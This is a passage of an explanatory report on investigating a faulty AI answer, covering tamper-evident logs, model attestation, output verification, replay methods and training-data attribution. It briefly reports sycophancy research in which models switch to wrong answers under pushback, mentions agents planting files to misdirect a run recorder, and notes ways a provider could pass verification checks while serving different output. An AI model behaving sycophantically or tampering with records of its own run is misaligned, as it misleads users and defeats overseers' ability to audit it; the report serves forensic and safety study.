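If an employee later changes "6 mL" to "2 mL" in entry 2, the hash of that entry changes, perhaps to 5b7e. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, 81c4, so the mismatch exposes the edit. But the employee could also put 5b7e into entry 3 and recompute that entry's hash, say to 90ee, which would make the whole chain look correct again.

An outside timestamp prevents this. Suppose the company sends the hash d027 to an independent timestamping service at 8:05 pm, and the service signs the hash and the time. A rewritten chain that ends in 90ee won't match the signed hash. The service receives only the hash, so it never sees the conversation. An edit made before 8:05 would still go unnoticed.

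Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Grouping entries into batches of 100, each with a combined hash, exposed changes to the last entry too. A forger could also keep two complete versions of the log and show each to different people. Only publishing the combined hashes outside the company exposed the second version. The test used a blockchain for this.

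A provider could also publish a hash through a timestamping service or a public transparency log, but both sides in a dispute would then have to trust whoever runs it. With a public blockchain, they don't have to agree on an operator in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that 1,000 blockchain entries would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network. At that price, a provider could publish one combined hash a minute for about $3.30 a day, however many answers it covered. At a billion answers a day, each one-minute batch would contain almost 700,000. The provider could combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, which joins them in pairs until only one remains. It could then prove that the parent's answer was in its batch by disclosing only 20 other hashes, without revealing anyone else's conversation.

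None of these methods can show that the software failed to log an event. Suppose the server had a memory fault between the search and the answer, but the recorder didn't log it. Entry 2 would still contain the hash of entry 1, and the chain and the timestamp would both be valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their recorder's goals. An entry that was false when it was written would also pass the checks.

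Investigators can find some gaps by comparing different companies' logs. If the phone maker recorded a request at 8:04 pm and the provider has no entry for it, one of the logs is wrong. This method can't reveal a fault that only the provider's own software could have detected, because no other company would have a record of it.

### Did the claimed model produce the answer?

Even an unaltered log may record the wrong model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list version attestation among the tools investigators lack. They want verifiable, timestamped proof that ties an output to the exact model version, configuration, retrieved data and serving software behind it.

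Model signing provides part of the proof. The provider signs a hash of the weights, and anyone who holds the weights file can check that it is the one the provider released. But the server may have loaded a different file, or it may have run the right one and still degraded the answers, as happened with the Claude bugs of 2025.

Secure hardware can link an answer to the software that produced it. A protected part of the processor measures the program it loads and signs that measurement with a key that outsiders can trace to the chip maker. IETF's *AIR v1* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body, describes a receipt, signed inside such hardware, that links the model's identity to hashes of the request and the response. If the parent's answer had such a receipt, an investigator could rule out a secretly substituted model, but not a hardware fault, because a chip that miscalculates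 could still sign a valid receipt.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that secure hardware only shifts trust to the chip maker and does not cover some AI chips, such as Google's TPUs. Song instead proposes a mathematical proof that a provider holds a record of a computation consistent with the model it has publicly committed to. The proof keeps the weights and hidden prompts secret. Producing it took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor for a very small model with 0.6 billion weights.

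The proof is poorly suited to detecting a one-digit error. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song designed it to catch providers that use cheaper models to save money, and a provider wouldn't save money by changing a "2" to a "6".

Outsiders can also try to identify a model from its behaviour. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) does this by asking harmless everyday questions many times and comparing how often each one-token answer appears. Such tests are useful because some sellers misstate which model they provide. Guan cites an audit of unofficial resale services in which 45.83 percent of the endpoints tested failed an identity check. However, a test run on Tuesday can identify only the model running that day, which may not be the one that gave the parent the wrong dose on Monday.

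### Checking a past answer with DiFR

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), short for Divergence-From-Reference, describes a way to check text that a model has already produced. The check requires the claimed model's weights, the full context, the sampling settings and the seed. Rerunning the model may give slightly different scores because of rounding, so the method measures the size of each difference instead of requiring an exact match.

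The method relies on a common way of sampling, in which the software adds a random number, generated from the seed, to each token's score and picks the highest total. The checker feeds the question and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token it would have picked at each position. The gap at that position is

(ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T·g[c])

where v is the checker's token, c the token in the answer, ℓ a token's score, T the temperature and g the random number. If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero.

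Suppose the answer contains "6", but the trusted copy gives "2" a total of 5.11 and "6" a total of 5.10. The gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding. If the totals were 8.30 and 3.10, the gap of 5.20 would suggest a different model, a wrong setting or a fault.

In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The checker therefore averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with correct runs. Karvonen and colleagues measure success by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. After 300 tokens, DiFR reached an AUC above 0.999 in detecting a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits.

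The results are weaker if the checker may wrongly flag at most 1 percent of correct runs. The table gives the AUC under that limit for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested.

| Deviation from the claimed setup | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
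| Stored intermediate results rounded to 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature. A dosing answer may have only 100 tokens, so DiFR works much better for checking a provider's general service than for checking one answer.

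An unusually large gap at the "6" could still be a valuable clue if the investigator knows what gap size is normal on that hardware. Among correctly generated Qwen tokens in the standard setup, the largest 0.1% of gaps were above 4.02 on one type of graphics processor and above 0.01 on another.

A variant, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's intermediate results. It detected the 4-bit rounding with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. The provider has to save the compressed data when the model answers. The comparison does not check the sampling step, so a provider could write any text it liked, run the right model over it and pass.

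A mismatch doesn't prove that a provider used the wrong model either. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, and two of the three that diverged most were using an older chat template. For a closed model such as the one in the medicine case, only the provider, or an expert it gives access to, can run the check.

### Sealing the record of a whole run

Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric, in the version described in October 2026, combines several of these protections. It saves each run of an AI agent as a capsule, a folder of ordinary files that someone can inspect or use for a replay. When the run ends, the software seals the capsule in several steps:

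1. It removes links and other special files that the agent could have planted to misdirect the recorder, and notes each removal as tampering.
2. It blacks out secrets that match a set of known patterns, then scans the files again.
3. It lists the hash of every evidence file in a manifest.
4. It signs the manifest, which exposes any later change to a listed file.
5. It can obtain an outside timestamp and adds the signature to a log that allows only additions.

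Sealing a NovaFabric capsule is optional, but nothing checks the hashes in an unsealed one. The verification tool also distinguishes between an intact capsule and a trustworthy one. Anyone can create a signing key or set up a timestamping service, so an investigator has to confirm independently who owns the ones used. NovaFabric exports the capsule as a signed file that includes the public key. A successful check with that key alone shows only that the contents are consistent with each other.

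Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes other limits of NovaFabric. It does not guarantee an exact replay of a model on someone else's servers. Its main replay mode reruns the agent's software with the stored model responses, which tests the software but not the model. It stores full prompts and responses by default, and its scan for secrets misses passwords and most personal data. A legal hold on one capsule blocks deletion of every capsule in the same registry, which would be hard to justify under European privacy law if millions of users shared that registry. Because the recorder fails open, a capsule may be incomplete, though the software tries to record the gap.

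The recorder also captures only what passes through the computer it runs on, so a capsule from the phone maker could contain the provider's reply of "6 mL" but nothing about the server that calculated it.

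## Replaying the answer to test a suspected cause

A genuine record shows what went into the answer, but not which part of that input led to "6 millilitres". To find out, an investigator can replay the answer by running the same model on the recorded context again. In an exact replay, the investigator tries to reproduce the original text token for token. In a statistical replay, the investigator runs the context thousands of times, with and without a suspected cause, and compares how often the error appears. A counterfactual replay changes the suspected cause but keeps the random numbers the software drew for the original answer.

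### Why the same input can give different answers

Sampling is the most familiar reason a replayed answer can differ from the original. An investigator can remove this variation by reusing the logged seed or setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. The text can still change because computers round numbers.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, the exact sum is 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits but still round, and a language model adds long lists of numbers in every layer, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the score of every token.

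The order of the additions changes with the batch size. In a large batch, each part of the graphics processor can work through whole sums by itself. In a small one, some parts would stand idle, so the software splits each sum between several of them and combines the partial results at the end. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the user can't see. Engineers often assumed that the order varies because the processor's parallel parts finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects this explanation, since a processor that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns the same result each time.

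The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

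Such differences begin where two tokens are almost equally probable. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that in three small models, the scores of the two leading tokens were within 0.1 of each other at about 1 percent of positions. Moving to another type of graphics processor typically changed the gap between the two scores by 0.063. In the medicine case, if "2" has a probability of 0.97 and "6" has 0.02, the gap is ln(0.97/0.02), or about 3.9, which is some 60 times the typical change. Rounding at that position would therefore hardly ever turn "2" into "6" at a temperature of zero.

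Rounding could still affect the dose indirectly, by changing an earlier word. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but most diverged quickly after the first mismatch. If an answer opens with the child's weight instead of the word "Give", the probability of "6" could be different when the model reaches the dose.

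An investigator should keep the prefix caching setting the same in every run. Prefix caching reuses earlier calculations when several requests begin with the same text. Verma gave models mathematics problems with and without it, and the setting changed the text of 34 to 47 percent of answers. Different wording is often harmless, and the setting had little effect on average accuracy, but between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of answers went from right to wrong, and roughly as many went from wrong to right. Effects of this size matter when investigating a failure that occurs about 2 percent of the time.

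### The price of repeatable answers

Batch-invariant kernels slow a service down. When Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short answers with a smaller model, standard software took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55, and a version with one improved kernel took 42.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that SGLang, an open-source program for running models, slows by about 34 percent on average in its repeatable mode. In one test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, and the repeatable mode produced one. SGLang can also repeat an answer at temperatures above zero if the request includes its own seed. An investigator of a consumer assistant would need that feature, because most assistants sample their answers.

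SGLang's repeatable mode applies to every request in a batch. Gond and colleagues found that when one request out of 11 needed a repeatable answer, the output for all 11 fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, first generates tokens at full speed, then recalculates them in groups of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system replaces it with the recalculated one, discards everything after it and continues from there. In the same test, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second. With such a system, a phone maker could request repeatable answers for medical questions only.

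These methods work only if the replay uses the same type of processor as the original. Cooper and colleagues compared three types of Nvidia processor at a temperature of zero. Depending on the model and the task, 31 to 100 percent of answers changed on at least one. An earlier method, LayerCast, reduced this to at most about half a percent by calculating with more digits. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order of addition in the layers that do most of the arithmetic. The answers then matched in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, and differed for 0.08 percent of problems in the twelfth. The remaining difference came from the attention step, which they had left unchanged.

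Changing the software can alter an answer even on the same processor. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) studied models whose weights are rounded to 8-bit integers and swapped one kernel for another that does the same job. None of the eight test answers matched at any of three model sizes. Integers add up to the same total in any order, so the differences must have arisen later, when the software multiplied the totals by scale factors and rounded the results. When Chen rebuilt the models with scale factors that are powers of two, all eight answers matched at every size. Multiplying a binary number by a power of two normally needs no rounding, because it is like moving a decimal point.

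The rebuilt models differ slightly from the originals, though they are about as good at predicting text. So an investigator can't rebuild a model this way after an overdose and treat it as the one that gave the answer. Most of these remedies make an answer exactly repeatable only if the provider was already using them when the parent asked.

### Why an exact replay may need strangers' requests

To reproduce the exact text on an ordinary server, an investigator has to recreate the batch. Verma's requirements for an exact replay include the other requests in the batch, their order and the state of the cache. With continuous batching, a 100-token answer may have passed through 100 different batches.

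The investigator may not have to read the strangers' conversations. Gond and colleagues explain that other requests affect a token's calculation only by changing how the software divides up the work, not through their content. Most of the kernels they examined give a request the same result as long as the total batch size stays the same. If a provider has logged each request's length and when it joined and left the batch, engineers could probably replace the strangers' conversations with meaningless text of the same length.

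This might fail for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's parts. The text of other users' requests in the same batch then affects how many tokens each part processes, and possibly the order in which numbers are added. Verma found that the mixture-of-experts models in one set of tests were at least as sensitive to the batch as an ordinary model with 8 billion weights, but did not record which parts the tokens used.

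If an exact replay produces "6" again, the record is complete enough to work with, though the investigator still doesn't know why the answer was wrong. If it produces "2", either the record lacks something or the original machine malfunctioned. An outdated driver on the replay machine could cause the same mismatch as a faulty chip in the original one, so a mismatch is weak evidence that the original machine malfunctioned.

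### Counting errors over thousands of runs

An investigator can do a statistical replay without the other users' requests or the original seed. They run the recorded context many times with new random numbers, change one element, run it the same number of times again, and compare the error rates. Suppose the provider does this in the medicine case, with and without the page about the weaker product. The figures for this example are invented.

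| Context | Replays | Replays with the error | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the page | 2,000 | 46 | 2.3% | 1.7 to 3.1% |
| Without the page | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% | 0.08 to 0.51% |

Each interval is the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. The two don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The page made the error about 11 times as common, but the second group had only four errors, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 32.

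The page made the overdose much more likely, but 97.7 percent of the replays with the page did not contain the error. The four cases in the second row show that the error could also sometimes occur by chance without the page. Whether this is enough to blame the page depends on the legal standard of evidence.

The investigator should define the error before the first run. A program that searches only for "6 mL" would miss "six millilitres" and "two doses of 3 mL", which are just as dangerous. A program can sort most of the 4,000 answers, and a person can read the doubtful ones without knowing which group each came from.

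The two groups of runs should also alternate on the same machines. If all the runs with the page happened on a busy evening and the rest early the next morning, the difference in load could affect the results. Comparing two sets of runs with identical contexts shows how much variation to expect when nothing has changed. When Verma compared attention backends, rerunning one model on the same backend changed less than 1 percent of its answers.

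Removing the page takes out the wrong strength, but it also shortens the context and removes the brand name, the dosing table and any warnings. In a narrower test, the investigator keeps the page and changes only "30 mg" to "90 mg". If the error disappears, the strength on the page caused it. If the error persists, the cause may be another part of the page, such as a table that gives doses in millilitres.

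A few replays are not enough. If the true error rate is 2.3 percent, there is a 63 percent chance that 20 replays would contain no error, and about a 10 percent chance that even 100 would contain none. A large provider can easily run 4,000. If its servers produce a billion answers a day, they generate that many in about a third of a second.

The same design can test other suspected causes. For example, the investigator can test for a server fault by comparing runs on the original server with runs on a healthy one. But testing many suspected causes will also produce false positives. If 20 of them have no effect, and the investigator accepts any difference that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time, one of the 20 will on average appear to matter. Repeating that test with new runs would usually expose the mistake.

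### When the error is too rare to count

Suppose the investigator runs the context 3,000 times and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent. The true rate is therefore probably below one in a thousand. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million clean runs. Even a rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit from 3,000 runs, would be dangerous in a popular product, because a million identical requests would lead to about 500 wrong doses.

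Measuring the probability of the logged answer takes less computing time than generating text token by token, because the model can process the context and the whole answer in a single pass and return the probability of each token. Multiplying these gives the probability of the exact answer, but that number is tiny for any long text. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the product is about 1 in 38,000, even though nothing about the answer is unusual. It is more useful to compare the probability of the "6" alone with and without the page.

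This measurement covers only the wording in the log, while replays also count errors in answers that begin differently. The measurement can mislead if the model generates reasoning before its answer. Once the reasoning contains "so 6 mL", the "6" in the final answer has a probability close to 1, whether or not the page is still in the context. The investigator should measure the probability where the error first appears.

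Importance sampling is one way to estimate the probability of an error that ordinary runs would almost never show. The researcher samples from an altered process that makes the error common, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the error is "6", which has a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and an altered version of the model raises that to 1 in 5. "6" would probably never appear in 500 ordinary runs, but it would appear about 100 times in 500 runs of the altered version. Each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, of an error, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, which is 1 in 10,000.

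*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to a single fixed question, as an investigator of one answer would. By adjusting the model's internal calculations to create an unsafe version, the researchers can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. A version that gives more harmful answers in general may not make more dosing errors, so the medicine case would probably need a different adjustment.

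*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton set the temperature to zero and varied the input to measure how often random inputs lead to a given output. They obtained the true rates from more than four billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that trigger the output, was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs.

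If the search finds no trigger, however, its estimate is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that this often happened with the rarest outputs. An investigator who took that zero literally would wrongly rule out the error. The best extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. If an output takes five steps to reach and each step has a one in ten chance, the output's probability is 1 in 100,000. Their estimates were closer to the truth on average, but the errors varied more between outputs. They argue that the choice of method should depend on which mistake is worse. For a medicine, an estimate that is too low is probably worse. Both studies used models with at most four layers and predicted only one token, so the results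 may not apply to a full answer from a commercial assistant.

Estimates like these can also help a provider judge the risk to other users. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest failure probability among the questions users have asked so far. A provider could do this for other questions about the same medicine, to predict further overdoses rather than explain the first.

### Would this answer have been different?

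The parent wants to know about one answer rather than a rate across many. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) introduces a form of replay for a single answer. Like DiFR, it assumes that the software picks the token with the highest total of score and random number. The investigator keeps the original random numbers, removes the page and has the model calculate new scores. In this invented example, the score is the natural logarithm of the token's probability.

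| Token | Random number | Probability with the page | Total | Probability without the page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | −0.40 | 0.97 | −0.43 | 0.99 | −0.41 |
| "6" | 3.80 | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.002 | −2.41 |

With the page, "6" has the higher total and the parent gets the wrong dose. Replaying the answer without the page, using the same random numbers, produces "2", so this overdose would not have happened. If the random number for "6" had been 6.50, "6" would have had the higher total with or without the page. Removing the page would not have changed that answer, even though the page makes the error ten times as likely in general.

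Resetting the seed does not always recover the original random numbers. If the investigator keeps the first half of the answer and lets the model continue, the software will use the first random numbers in the sequence for a token in the middle of the answer. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the random number generator's state at every token, which takes about 16 whole numbers per token in a widely used software library.

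The researchers tested the method on a story generated by Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in which Captain Lyra finds treasure but loses everyone she loves. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The story diverged after a few tokens when they used new random numbers. When they reused the original ones, the next sentence stayed the same, but the story ended happily. Changing a name altered the ending, so an investigator can't assume that a small edit to the context will have only a small effect on the dose.

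Counterfactual replay can also reveal effects that don't appear in overall figures. Chatzi and colleagues had the same model generate census entries for 114 fictional people, and the median income was the same for men and women. When they changed a person's sex but kept the same random numbers, income usually stayed the same or fell for men changed to women, and usually stayed the same or rose for women changed to men.

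The result depends on the sampling method. Two methods can give every token the same probability and still pick different tokens when the probabilities change, even if each method's random numbers stay fixed. The investigator therefore has to use the server's sampling method.

If nobody logged the random numbers, an investigator can use the text to infer numbers that would have produced it, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes. Many sets of numbers fit, so the investigator gets a range of possible alternative answers instead of one. With the probabilities in the table, about one inferred set in ten would still give "6" without the page, compared with one in 500 replays using new random numbers.

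The share is higher because the parent did receive a "6", which is evidence that the draw favoured it. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this kind of replay always makes the observed token more probable. This can mislead when the token means something else in the changed answer. If the new text has reached "children under" at the same position, the numbers will favour "6" as an age, which has nothing to do with the dose.

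### How a replay can mislead

Engineers need the original model to replay the answer. If the provider has retired the model and deleted its weights, they can test whether the page misleads the newer version, but they can't measure how likely the error was that evening. Outsiders also have to trust the provider about which version it ran, unless the provider can prove it.

The replay should use the recorded page, not a new search. If the publisher has since corrected the page, 2,000 runs with the live version might contain no errors, and the investigator would wrongly rule the page out. Less visible parts of the context can also change. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt. When their runs extended over two calendar days, up to 37.6 percent of the results differed for that reason alone, which looked like an effect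 of the hardware. An investigator can avoid this by feeding the recorded tokens directly to the model.

Removing one element can change everything after it. Without the page, the assistant might have searched again, and there is no record of what that search would have returned. In a longer chat, the parent's later messages respond to earlier answers and make little sense once those answers change. The investigator can keep the later messages and search results as they were, but is then testing a conversation that is very unlikely to have happened. The test is more reliable when the suspected cause comes shortly before the error, as the page does in the medicine case.

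A replay can also miss a cause when either of two elements is enough to produce the error. Suppose a note in the assistant's memory, saved from an earlier chat, also gave the weaker strength. If the investigator removed only the page or only the note, the other could still mislead the model, so the error rate would fall only after both were removed. Testing every combination of ten elements would take 1,024 sets of runs, so the investigator has to use the record to choose the most plausible combinations.

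Because a replay starts from the recorded context, it can't reveal a fault that occurred earlier. If a server fault made the search tool return the wrong page, every run with the recorded context would include that page, and an investigator comparing runs would identify the page as the cause. To find the server fault, the investigator would also have to rerun the search.

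## Looking for the cause inside the model and its training

Even if the replays have ruled out the server as the cause and confirmed that the page about the weaker product raised the error rate, the investigator still doesn't know why the model sometimes applied one product's figures to another. To find out, someone at the provider has to examine the weights and perhaps the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating the results of this examination as forensic indicators, not automatic proof of a cause, because in large models they are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

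| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Version comparison | The recorded context, older versions of the model, and copies saved during training | The version or training stage in which the error became common |
| Training-data attribution | The answer, the weights and the training data | A ranking of training examples by their estimated effect on the answer |
| Attribution graph | The context and one token of the answer | A diagram of the internal steps that led to that token |
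| Reasoning trace | The text the model generated before its answer | An account of the answer in ordinary words |

Researchers can judge such a method properly only if they already know the true cause, so the best experiments plant one.

### Comparing versions and training stages

Developers first pre-train a model on a huge collection of text, then use supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. If the provider saved a copy after each stage, its engineers can replay the parent's question on every copy. If the error rate jumped from 0.1 to 2.3 percent during preference training, they would know to examine that stage next.

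Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, did this with OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developer publishes a copy of the model from each training stage. They asked 1,000 factual questions that the model could answer correctly, objected to each answer, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. The rate rose from 12 percent after fine-tuning to 32 percent after preference training.

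They then tested the suspected cause. In about half of the preference data, a large model had written all the preferred answers and a small model all the rejected ones. Training on that half alone produced a rate of 35 percent. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. This is much stronger evidence than the rise between stages, because only the labels changed.

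Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about where sycophancy begins. They ran three tests on three open models, including OLMo 3 7B, and found that the fine-tuned models, before preference training, already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score measured after it. In the test most like Blank's, a user disputes correct answers to maths and medical questions more and more forcefully. OLMo's sycophancy rate in that test was 78.4 percent before any fine-tuning and 60.5 percent after it, and rose only to 63.8 percent during preference training.

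Both results may be right, since the tests used different questions and different amounts of pressure. But which stage appeared responsible depended on the test. An investigator of the overdose should therefore compare versions on the recorded context rather than on a general set of dosing questions.

Engineers can also compare two versions of a model without knowing what to look for. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that runs both versions on the same texts and lists the tokens that the newer one rates as more probable. It can reveal what fine-tuning changed even when the texts are unrelated to the changed behaviour. Other methods compare the models' internal signals, but *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports that using a language model to describe differences in the answers works about as well. Internal comparisons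 can also produce false differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a toy experiment in which an apparent difference between two models appeared or disappeared depending on the comparison tool's settings.

Even an accurate comparison of model versions can lead investigators to rule out the real cause. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblin metaphors to training for the Nerdy personality, which it retired in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so anyone who compared only those two versions might have ruled the personality out. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Developers often reuse a model's outputs to train the next one, so a behavior can continue after they remove the reward that created it.

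### Tracing an answer to training data

A single public collection of training text, FineWeb, contains up to 15 trillion tokens, and *Tracing the Data Trail* points out that a model's weights don't link back to the data by default. Influence functions estimate the missing link. For a training document d and an answer q, the score is

influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L(q) is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, and L(d) is the model's average error in predicting the document's tokens. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the quantity after it rises fastest. H describes how sharply the overall training error curves as the weights change. A document gets a high score if adjusting the weights to predict it better would also make the answer more probable.

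Text matching is simpler. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's own models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. BM25, an older search formula, ranks documents by the distinctive words they share with a query. In the medicine case, either method could find pages that mention the brand and "6 mL", whether or not those pages affected the model.

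Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested both approaches by teaching a small model invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught each one. For a fact that appeared in N documents, they checked how many of the N highest-ranked documents contained it. EK-FAC, a common version of influence functions, found 70 percent of the correct documents when each fact appeared in one document and 45 percent when each appeared in 50. Over the same range, a related method, TRAK, fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent. BM25 did well throughout, but the facts contained unusual words, which made the test easier for it.

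These results are discouraging for the overdose investigation, because dosing information about a popular medicine probably appears on thousands of pages. Yu and colleagues found that the useful evidence is in a few tokens of a document and that standard methods obscure it by averaging across tokens. They counted only the highest-scoring tokens and changed how they calculated the gradients, which raised the share of the right documents they found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

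Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, went further and retrained the model after removing the suspect documents. They mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and training on this mix made the model give misaligned answers on other subjects too. They then used each method to select 6,000 documents to remove.

| Method of choosing | Share of the planted documents found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
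|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Probe that detects a pattern in the model's internal signals | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model that reads each document | 97.3% | 0% |

Influence functions found far more of the planted documents than random choice did, but removing their selection hardly helped more.

The methods did worse on behaviours that nobody had planted. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo on 25,000 examples, removed the 10 percent that each method ranked highest for a behaviour, and retrained. For six of the seven behaviours, all except refusing harmful requests, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. For example, the model still told people that their feelings were valid, although only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained anything like that phrase.

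Rosser and Lee suspect that many of these habits existed before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. A reader's comment on their post supports this with results from an attempt to repeat part of the study. The model scored 69 percent on one measure before fine-tuning, compared with 29 percent in the original study, though the questions may have differed.

Blank and colleagues had the same difficulty with sycophancy. They filtered out up to 60,000 of roughly 260,000 preference pairs and saw little improvement. No single pair looked sycophantic, and the effect came from a slight tendency spread over the whole collection. By contrast, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that removing flagged examples and retraining significantly reduced OLMo 2 7B's compliance with certain harmful requests, which it had learned during preference training.

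Attribution therefore seems to work best when a fairly small, recognisable group of examples taught the behaviour. A false dosing table copied across several websites might be such a group, but a general tendency to copy numbers from whatever page is in the context probably wasn't learned from one.

### Why influence does not make an example necessary

Suppose an influence score shows that one forum post raised the probability of "6" from 0.0199 to 0.0200. The post influenced the answer, but without it, 199 out of every 200 such overdoses would still have happened.

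A training document can influence an answer without being necessary for it, especially when other documents repeat the same information. If 50 documents contain the same false claim, removing all of them might change the answer even if removing any one would not. Similarly, a note in the assistant's memory could hide the effect of the page in a replay.

The direct way to check whether a training example caused the error is to remove the example, retrain the model and see whether the error remains. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports such a check on a small model that was rewarded, through reinforcement learning, for answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Retraining without the rewarded examples lowered the rate of that response by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other examples had no effect.

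In a closely related experiment, three training runs with identical settings produced the behaviour in 100, 40 and 70 percent of test prompts. A single retrained model could therefore behave differently by chance alone. Attribution scores for individual examples were also unstable. One method did no better than guessing in the first run and seemed to work in the second. When Nautiyal generated new answers from that second model, however, the method's performance was again close to guessing.

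An investigator would therefore need several retrained models, and Yu and colleagues call even one retraining of a large model "computationally prohibitive". Assuming a full run costs $20 million, five runs with the forum post and five without would cost $200 million, and random variation between runs could still hide the post's effect. Repeating only a late stage, such as fine-tuning, is much cheaper, so the check is realistic mainly when version comparison has already pointed to that stage.

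*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. For example, a provider might prefer a method that traces the harmful answer to a website over one that traces it to the provider's own fine-tuning data. The provider should name its method before running it and report the results of at least one other method.

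### Tracing the computation behind one token

An attribution graph traces how a model produced one output, so it seems ideal for investigating a one-off failure. Anthropic's researchers introduced the technique in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). They first train a replacement model that imitates part of the original using "features", internal signals that often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given context, they then calculate how strongly each feature contributed to other features and to the chosen token. They delete the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

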